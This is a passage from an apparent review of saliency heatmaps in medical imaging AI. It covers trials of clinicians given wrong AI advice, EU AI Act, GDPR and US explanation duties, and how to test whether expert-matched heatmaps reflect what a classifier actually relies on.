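Suppose an explanation makes people more accepting in general, so that the shares of correct and wrong model answers they accept both rise by $\delta$. If the model is right with probability $p$, people's accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\delta$. With a model that is right 75% of the time, a ten-point rise in acceptance raises accuracy by five points, even though people also accept more of the model's mistakes. A trial therefore has to report how people did when the model was wrong.

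### Getting people to look again

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether people went back to the X-ray after reading an AI's advice. The 56 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The researchers prepared the advice themselves and made it wrong for six X-rays. Half the participants could also open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The other half received only the advice.

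When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. The card did not simply make them accept more advice. But looking longer doesn't guarantee a correct decision, and Han and colleagues treat their evidence that fewer people adopted wrong advice without checking it as exploratory. The card contained no heatmap, and the study didn't compare it with one. The card also reminded participants what an effusion looks like, which might have helped them without any AI.

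The format of a written explanation can matter too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation from language models and found that radiologists performed best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Text and heatmaps may work differently, but the result shows that an explanation can resemble how experts work and still make their decisions worse.

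### Liking the explanation and trusting the model

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues present PASTA, a benchmark covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images, with 633,000 ratings from 24 people. Among other things, raters judged whether each explanation was consistent with how they would explain the predicted label, which is close to a definition of plausibility. They generally preferred heatmaps to explanations that list concepts.

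The researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings, and used it to adjust an attribution method called RISE. RISE covers an image with many random masks and gives more weight to masks through which the model still recognises the object. The adjusted version weights each mask by

$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{rating}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{model}}$$

where $S_{\text{rating}}$ is the predicted human rating and $S_{\text{model}}$ is the model's score for the label. For one picture, moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and cut a faithfulness score from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap had begun to highlight spurious regions and leave out others. For another picture, a $\lambda$ of 0.7 slightly improved both scores, so a moderate weight on human preferences need not harm faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that optimising for preference alone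 ignores what the model does.

Preferences also depend on who needs the explanation and why. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated explanations of software that recognises anatomy and gave the saliency map the lowest average satisfaction score. One surgeon objected that it highlighted the most obvious boundaries more than the areas between structures, where surgery is most dangerous.

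People's judgements by eye of how well a saliency map matches an object differ from the usual measures. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether saliency maps fitted the objects in pictures. Participants accepted maps that covered too much more readily than maps that covered too little. This probably favours Grad-CAM, whose coarse heatmaps can spread well beyond the area an expert marked. Judgements also changed when the researchers drew the same kind of map as a heatmap, as contour lines or as a plain mask. A designer can therefore make a match look better without changing the model or even the attribution scores.

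The evidence on trust is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Greater trust is desirable only if the model is reliable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received wrong predictions performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a satisfaction survey would have favored the wrong design.

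### What clinicians did with wrong advice

Researchers in the United States tested deliberately biased models on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They first worked without AI, and 73.0% of their judgements were correct. They then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a biased model in three others. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw image explanations. The table shows the change from 73.0%, in percentage points:

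| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the fault was visible. Most of the harm remained, although supporters of matching argue that a mismatch warns people of a fault, and this one should have had a good chance of doing so. The clinicians may not have noticed the mismatch, or may not have known what to conclude from it.

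A second randomised study used explanations that were human-like by design. Its 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that appeared to come from an AI. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly mattered to the AI, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. In fact, three radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the examples. Participants' diagnostic accuracy was as follows:

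| Advice | With boxes | With a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, participants shown boxes diagnosed clearly more accurately than those shown examples. When it was wrong, more than 70% of diagnoses were wrong in both groups, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. If the advice is right 75% of the time, average accuracy is 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples, and the five-point difference comes entirely from cases where the advice was right.

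Participants also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with boxes, and followed it more quickly whether it was right or wrong, but they did not rate it as significantly more useful. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether advice with boxes is better or worse than advice alone.

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that did not study explanations, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. To help people catch a model's mistakes, an explanation has to overcome this tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

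Across studies, explanations have no consistent effect on clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that compared AI with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. The review defined explanations broadly, so these figures are not specific to heatmaps.

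### How a plausible heatmap can make a mistake more convincing

Suppose a model wrongly reports pneumonia, and its heatmap highlights the lower part of a lung, where pneumonia often appears. The doctor may take this plausible location as a sign that the model is competent, look briefly at the highlighted area, and read a harmless shadow there as disease, even though a plausible location doesn't establish that the patient has pneumonia.

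*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence and did not evaluate the content of each one. The mere presence of an explanation could therefore increase over-reliance, which would help explain why highlighting irrelevant bone density did so little to warn clinicians.

Checking also takes time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that explanations prevent people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks an answer when

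$$q\,d\,L > c$$

Here $q$ is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ is the time and effort of checking.

With invented numbers, let $q = 0.1$, $d = 0.5$, $L = 100$ and $c = 4$. The expected benefit of checking, $qdL$, is 5, which is more than $c$, so the doctor checks. If a plausible heatmap lowers the doctor's estimate of $q$ to 0.05, the benefit falls to 2.5 and the doctor accepts the answer unchecked, although the model is as likely to be wrong as before. An explanation that makes checking easier, lowering $c$ to 2, would get the doctor to check even with the lower estimate. The card in Han and colleagues' study may have worked this way, because it gave people something specific to verify in the image.

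A heatmap can save the doctor time by directing them to one part of the image, but it may also make a second look seem unnecessary. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the doctor can tell from the highlighted region alone that the answer is wrong.

### When explanations helped

The best evidence that heatmaps can expose a faulty model comes from people who were trying to understand the model rather than make a diagnosis. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues asked 1,150 people recruited online to predict a model's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps, so nobody could succeed just by reading the answer off a heatmap.

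One model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After three sessions, participants who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of its answers correctly, and those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84.1%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, also helped. A control group that saw maps unrelated to the model scored 61.4%, so the benefit came from information about the model rather than from having a picture to study.

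Heatmaps also helped a little when a model classified leaves by details that non-experts don't know. They did not help at all with a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when the important regions of two classes look alike. For example, a heatmap can show that the model used a fox's ears, but not which feature of the ears misled it.

More faithful heatmaps were not more useful to people. Some of the methods that did best on a deletion test were among the least useful. With only six methods, this is weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness conflict. Still, it suggests that even if a human-like heatmap is good evidence of trustworthy reasoning when it is faithful, the person looking at it may be unable to use that evidence.

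Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, found no benefit from heatmaps in a study of 180 students. The students learned about a network that names bird species, then predicted which images it would get right. Students who had seen any of five kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from those who had seen no explanation. Students did better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes that would alter the answer. Heatmaps also did not help students tell more reliable networks from less reliable ones when all the networks had answered correctly. The paper gives no effect sizes for these comparisons. Bird species often differ in small details, so the result fits the explanation Colin and colleagues gave for the foxes.

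Heatmaps can also help people accept a right answer. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a case in which the AI correctly identified Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, from a photograph. Clinicians who saw explanations improved their predictions more, and were more confident, than those who saw only the AI's answer. An expert thought the saliency map drew attention to the slant of the eyes, a classic sign. This is a real benefit, but one well-chosen example can't show whether the map would also have made a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same gap on a larger scale, because it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

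The successful cases suggest when an explanation can reveal a fault. Participants saw the husky model make many predictions, so they could notice a pattern. They also needed no training to see that snow is not part of a wolf. By contrast, the hospital clinicians each saw only three biased predictions, while trying to diagnose patients. Specific evidence may also help, since explanations that cited particular evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12% in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI. These studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them suggests what to test next but can't show which condition made the difference.

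The husky heatmaps exposed the fault because they highlighted the snow, whereas a person would look at the animal. If an alignment loss had moved the highlighting onto the animals while the network still used the snow, participants would have lost the clue that helped them.

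## Would expert-matched saliency meet legal explanation duties?

Researchers often give the law as a reason to study heatmaps. Stefani and colleagues, for instance, introduce their comparison of heatmaps with human gaze by citing the transparency and human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires certain organisations to give certain people the information they need for a task, such as overruling a system or understanding a decision. It doesn't mention heatmaps or agreement with experts. Whether a heatmap is enough depends on who receives it and what they have to do with it.

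### Who owes an explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them. For a chest X-ray classifier, the provider would be a software company and the deployer a hospital. The strictest duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first group covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The second covers AI that serves a safety function in a product, if the product needs independent assessment and falls under an EU law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Diagnostic software usually falls in the second group.

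| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | What a heatmap could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and independent assessors | Documentation showing that the system complies | Test results, if the provider also shows that the heatmaps are faithful |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Help with single outputs, if the instructions explain how to read it |
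| Article 14 | Provider, through the design | People who oversee the system | The means to understand, question and override it | Help, if it makes mistakes easier to notice |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Very little |

**Article 11** requires the provider to write technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies, which are the independent organisations that assess products. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, how people labelled the data, and test reports. A heatmap explains one output for one image, so it can't describe the general logic. A provider could report that heatmaps peaked inside radiologists' outlines in, say, 80% of test images, but it would also have to document tests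 of the heatmaps' faithfulness to claim that the system uses the same evidence as radiologists.

Annex IV documentation could also show how the match came about. An alignment loss is part of what the system optimises for, and the expert marks are part of its training data, so both seem to belong in the documentation. An assessor who reads about them will know that the developer trained the model to match the experts' marks, which makes the match weaker evidence.

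Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The provider must also supply complete and correct instructions for use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*). *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, lists several requirements in the Article that explainability techniques can help meet. Some of these apply only "where applicable", so the Article doesn't oblige every provider to include an explanation tool.

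A provider that includes a heatmap has to describe it correctly. If the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, the provider would be wrong to tell doctors in the instructions that it shows what the software relied on. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu (recitals state a law's purposes and guide its interpretation), deployers must also be able to understand a system's strengths and limitations. A heatmap doesn't show, for example, whether the software is less accurate on X-rays from portable machines.

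**Article 14** comes closest to describing a use for heatmaps. It requires that the person overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, and gives interpretation tools as an example of what can help. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Article's overall aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

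A heatmap should therefore count towards Article 14 to the extent that it helps overseers do these things. A familiar-looking heatmap could make them harder. In the trials described earlier, explanations did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. A provider could also meet the duty to enable correct interpretation in other ways, such as warning doctors about the kinds of image the software often fails on.

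Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. A heatmap doesn't show what role the AI played. It would be the same whether a doctor reached a diagnosis first and checked it against the software or accepted the software's answer in a busy clinic.

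The right covers only Annex III systems, excluding those used in critical infrastructure. Annex III includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or helps authorities decide who may receive public healthcare, but it doesn't include ordinary diagnosis. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. On this reading, even a faithful explanation would be inadequate if the recipient couldn't use it to find a mistake.

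### When the duties start, and which details are still missing

In July 2026, legislators postponed the high-risk duties with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which include medical devices. Many papers still give the earlier start date of August 2026.

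A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A chest X-ray classifier launched in early 2028 and never redesigned might therefore never have to meet these articles. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

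Legislators did not postpone Article 86, so its right to an explanation applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, in December 2027 for Annex III. The exemption for existing products also refers to the whole Act, so it would include Article 86. Read literally, these provisions give the right little practical effect before December 2027, although a court might disagree.

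Providers and deployers already have a more modest duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems. Under the amended text, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A hospital could meet part of this duty by teaching doctors that a heatmap over the right region doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct.

The details of the postponed duties are still unsettled. Companies would normally rely on harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical ones. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The preamble to the 2026 amendment gives one reason for the postponement as the delay in standards and guidance. The amended Act requires the Commission to request more standards without undue delay, including some that would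 help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include Articles 11, 13 and 14. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product law, but none for guidance on explanations. For Article 86, companies in Austria can consult the Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which has a chapter on responding to requests but isn't binding on courts.

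For medical software, the Commission may also limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A company designing an X-ray classifier for 2028 therefore can't yet be sure how much of Articles 11, 13 and 14 will apply.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Because there are no official criteria, researchers have proposed their own. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten explanation methods that work with any kind of model. They first decided which properties each provision requires, considering faithfulness, robustness and complexity. An explanation is robust if small, irrelevant changes to the input don't alter it and others can't easily manipulate it. Complexity covers properties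 such as how few features the explanation contains.

They then gave each method a mark from 1 to 5 for each property, after reviewing the literature. ChatGPT drafted the first marks, and the researchers changed every one of them. Dividing a mark by 5 gives a score no higher than 1. If $\lambda_s$ is how strongly a provision requires property $s$, the score for a group of properties is the weighted average

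$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s\,\text{score}_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

with $\lambda_s = 1$ for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the plain average over the groups that the provision requires. A method gets zero if it is the wrong kind for the task, for instance if it explains only single outputs and the provision requires a description of the whole system.

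For Article 86, Sovrano and colleagues treated stability as mandatory (weight 1) and resistance to manipulation as partly required (weight 0.5). Anchors, a method that explains an output with a short if–then rule, has a mark of 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness is $(1\times0.2 + 0.5\times0.6)/1.5 = 0.33$. The table shows the results of the same procedure for four methods, including RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP scores to build sets of rules.

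| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few features | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11 with Annex IV, with 0.76. It ranked first because Sovrano and colleagues read every provision as requiring faithfulness and robustness, while the required complexity varied with the audience. They base this reading on the purpose of legal explanations, which is to support accountability, human control and people's rights. An explanation can't do this if it gives the wrong reasons or changes when nothing relevant has changed.

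Their criteria do not include agreement with experts, so a method does not score higher for producing heatmaps that look like a radiologist's. Under these criteria, an explanation that correctly reveals discrimination counts as faithful, even if its content is unwelcome. If a provider trained such an explanation to look more acceptable without changing the model, the explanation's score would fall.

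These scores are the researchers' expert judgements, not official tests, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 to test how much the results depended on their reading of the law, and the rankings did not change. They did not test the marks this way, although the marks matter more. SHAP's two top marks for faithfulness are for exact SHAP values, which can't feasibly be computed for an image with many parts. If both marks fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just below Anchors' score. A fall of this size is plausible, since SHAP was among the least faithful methods in the VisFIS experiments.

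The study also provides little evidence about the heatmaps that developers most often train to match experts. It compares only methods that work with any model, which excludes input gradients, Grad-CAM and class activation maps because they require access to a network's internal workings.

### Meaningful information about the logic involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, even if the dates in the AI Act change. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) explain that GDPR Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts such decisions and lets people request human intervention and contest the result. Prajescu and Confalonieri infer an implicit right to an explanation, because it is hard to contest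 a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and understandable. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result could be sufficient.

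The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the duty. A heatmap that reproduces an expert's marks explains the procedure applied to a person's data only if the model relied on what the expert marked. Most heatmaps also fall short of the Court's suggestion. A gradient map for a chest X-ray doesn't show how much narrower the heart would have to be for the software to call it normal. Occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered, but a grey square over the heart doesn't represent a change that could occur in a patient.

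Companies sometimes refuse to explain a system, claiming that the details are trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A company therefore can't decide for itself to disclose only a heatmap.

These GDPR rules mainly concern decisions made solely by automated means, so they may not apply when a doctor makes the final diagnosis. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21), the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue by analogy that a software diagnosis is an automated decision if the hospital almost always follows it, but this argument is untested where the doctor has also looked at the X-ray.

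### Credit denials and medical devices in the United States

United States law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since long before deep learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, either in the notice itself or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, even if an applicant might not see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness.

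Suppose a credit model relied heavily on the age of an applicant's car, but an experienced loan officer would have cited income. Citing income instead of the car would make the explanation more human-like, but it would violate Regulation B. Faithful attribution scores could help the lender find the model's actual reasons, and they provide enough detail for Regulation B, which doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

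The commentary leaves lenders some choice of method. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of credit history. People who only just qualified average 28 and 20, so credit history is the bigger shortfall. All applicants average 35 and 22, so income is the bigger shortfall in that comparison. Both reasons would be accurate. They differ because they use different reference groups, much as SHAP scores depend on the reference input.

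For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on broader and less binding guidance. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. A manufacturer could include heatmaps, but the principles don't require them or treat their agreement with doctors as proof of safety.

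US law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a human-like heatmap to a chest X-ray classifier can't exempt it from FDA regulation.

### Part of the documentation, or proof in a dispute

Saliency is most defensible as a legal compliance tool when its role is limited. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that companies keep detailed SHAP analyses in the technical documentation and show users a simpler summary, within a system that also includes data governance and human oversight. For image software, a provider could use heatmaps during development to look for shortcuts the model has learned, record the faults it found and fixed, and tell hospitals which faults remain. Finding a fault before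 the product reaches patients helps both the company and the assessor.

A dispute is different because the two sides want different conclusions, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues. A bank that has refused a loan wants its decision to look justified, and it chooses the explanation method, the settings and the reference data. The applicant sees only the result. Because there is no agreed correct explanation, the applicant can't easily show that the bank should have chosen a different explanation.

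With the earlier invented match rates of 90% for sound models and 30% for models with shortcuts, one match raised an observer's confidence from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that the provider tries five methods and shows only the best result, and that each has an independent chance of producing a match. A sound model will almost certainly match at least once. For a model with a shortcut, the chance is $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$, so a match raises the observer's confidence to only

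$$\frac{1}{1+0.83} = 0.55$$

Real methods share many errors, so their results wouldn't be independent and the loss would be smaller. But the observer usually doesn't know how many methods the provider tried. Providers can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a related problem that can arise without bad faith. A bank's model may behave simply or erratically around an applicant's data, and the applicant can't tell which from the explanation alone. They propose making the provider responsible for stating, on a card that accompanies the explanation, what people can and can't conclude from it.

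The provider's interests affect other evidence too, since a company also chooses which accuracy figures to advertise. But accuracy is easier than saliency for someone else to check, because an independent hospital can run the software on its own patients and count the mistakes. A regulator could limit the provider's choice of saliency evidence by naming the attribution method and its settings before seeing any results. The regulator would still need to know that the method is faithful for that model.

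The argument is also weaker against an explanation that harms the provider's own case. If a company's heatmap highlights a hospital's marker, the company had no reason to choose that heatmap for its appearance, so a court could reasonably take it more seriously than a heatmap that covers the heart. An unfaithful method might still have highlighted the marker by mistake, and the company should have a chance to show this.

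Some authorities can obtain more than a provider chooses to present. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. For certain systems built on general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office can order operators to give it access to the system itself, which lets it change an input and observe the result.

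### A patient who contests a diagnosis

Suppose that in 2029 an EU hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray a patient's chest while she lies in bed. The software reports an enlarged heart with 88% confidence, and its heatmap covers the heart. A doctor agrees and starts treatment. A few weeks later, a doctor elsewhere tells her that her heart is normal. The beam in a portable X-ray usually enters from the front, which leaves the heart farther from the detector and makes it look bigger. The patient complains, and the hospital sends her the heatmap.

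The heatmap matches where a radiologist would look, but the suspected mistake is in how the software judged the heart's size. The table lists what she might want to know.

| The patient's question | What the heatmap answers | Where else she might find an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the X-ray scored highest? | The heart, according to one attribution method | |
| Did the software rely on the heart? | Unknown, unless someone has shown that the heatmap is faithful | Tests on the software |
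| Did it compare the heart with the width of the chest? | Nothing | Tests on altered X-rays |
| Did it allow for the portable machine? | Nothing | Instructions for use, technical documentation |
| How often is it wrong for patients like her? | Nothing | Accuracy figures for similar patients and machines |
| Would a standard X-ray have changed the result? | Nothing | A new X-ray |
| Did the doctor judge the X-ray independently? | Nothing | The doctor and the medical record |

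The heatmap is a full answer only to the first question, which is the least useful to her. It could have helped her case if it had highlighted something irrelevant, such as a marker that identifies the portable machine. But a heatmap over the heart isn't a defence, because software that doesn't account for the machine's effect would produce the same heatmap.

Several of the law's explanation duties would not help her get the other answers. Article 86 doesn't cover her, because ordinary diagnostic software isn't in Annex III. If the software is new enough for Articles 13 and 14 to apply, the company owes its instructions to the hospital and the Article 11 documentation to the authorities. Under the GDPR, she can get a copy of her medical records, including the X-ray. To demand information about the software's logic, she would probably have to show that the doctor's agreement was a formality.

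She may get further by claiming compensation from the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective. She could ask for the software's error rates on portable X-rays, which would bear more directly on her claim than the heatmap.

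She would still have to prove that she suffered harm and, in most cases, that the defect caused it. The manufacturer might reply that it had warned doctors in its instructions not to judge heart size from portable X-rays. The dispute would then be about whether the hospital had received this warning and whether the doctor had followed it. A new X-ray taken in the standard way could show whether her heart is enlarged, but not whether the software makes the same mistake with other patients.

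## What verification would need

A new X-ray can show whether one patient's heart is enlarged, but finding out whether the software makes the same mistake with other patients requires testing the software itself. If its saliency map matches radiologists' marks, testers still have to work through the other possible reasons for the match.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend starting with a claim that a result could refute. In an example about neurons, they revise a vague statement until it names a change to the network, a predicted effect and a rival explanation. The claim "the model looks at the heart" needs similar revision. If the model compares the width of the heart with the width of the chest, removing a hospital's marker from the corner of the X-ray should change almost none of its answers, but if it relies on the marker, many should change. Testers should decide what counts as "almost none",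 say 2%, before they see the results.

### An invented classifier

Suppose a company sells software that detects enlarged hearts. One of the hospitals that supplied its training data treats sicker patients and puts a small marker in the corner of its X-rays. The marker therefore appears on 90% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and 10% of the normal ones. In a test set with the same pattern, the software gives these right answers:

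| | Marker in the corner | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 441 of 450 (98%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Normal heart | 20 of 50 (40%) | 432 of 450 (96%) |

The company reports only the overall accuracy, 91.3%, and how well the model's input-gradient attribution matches the regions radiologists outlined. Those regions, the heart and the chest wall on either side, cover 35% of the image and contain 84% of the attribution. The company required 50% to pass. The fault is visible in the table, but only someone who already suspected the marker would sort the X-rays as the table does.

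### Disclosing how the match came about

Testers first need to know whether the company trained for the match, which attribution method it used, and how it chose the final model. In the example, the company trained 25 versions with an alignment loss on input gradients and kept the one with the best match, so a good match was almost guaranteed.

The criterion a company uses to choose a model can also change which training method appears to work. Dembinsky and colleagues first chose models by their accuracy with random shortcuts, then repeated the analysis using reliance, plausibility or faithfulness instead. The best training objective could change with the criterion, and improving a model on one criterion did not reliably improve it on the others.

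The company should also disclose the settings of the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that can define an attribution:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference input;
- the path from the reference to the actual input;
- how the method alters inputs;
- what quantity it passes back through the network.

With SHAP, for example, the company could fill a missing part of an X-ray with values from any other X-ray, or only with values that fit the parts still visible. The two methods can give different results when the parts don't vary independently, as with the two sides of a chest.

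Disclosure can't rule out a shortcut. It shows how much weight to give the match, provided that the company's records are complete.

### Measuring the match with held-out methods

The held-out saliency method should differ in kind from the one used in training. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also use gradients, so for this software, agreement with them is hardly independent confirmation. The heatmap should also explain the label the model chose, because in practice nobody knows the correct one.

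For the invented classifier, the attribution divides as follows:

| Attribution method | Inside the radiologists' outline | On the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients (used in training) | 84% | 1% |
| SmoothGrad | 81% | 1% |
| SHAP | 55% | 27% |
| Occlusion | 52% | 31% |

All four methods pass the company's 50% mark, even though occlusion puts 31% of the attribution on a marker that covers about 1% of the image. Testers should therefore measure the share of attribution inside the outline and also look for concentrations outside it. Checking all four methods this way can show that the match isn't specific to the trained method, but it can't rule out a weakness that all the methods share or a shortcut inside the outline, such as pacemaker wires.

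### Retraining with meaningless marks

The company next checks whether the radiologists' marks made any difference by training new copies of the classifier with random or inverted marks and keeping everything else the same. Random marks worked as well as human ones for HINT but not for VisFIS, so each training procedure needs its own control. For this classifier, the random marks have to fall anywhere in the image, because hearts sit in nearly the same place and swapping outlines between patients would not be random enough.

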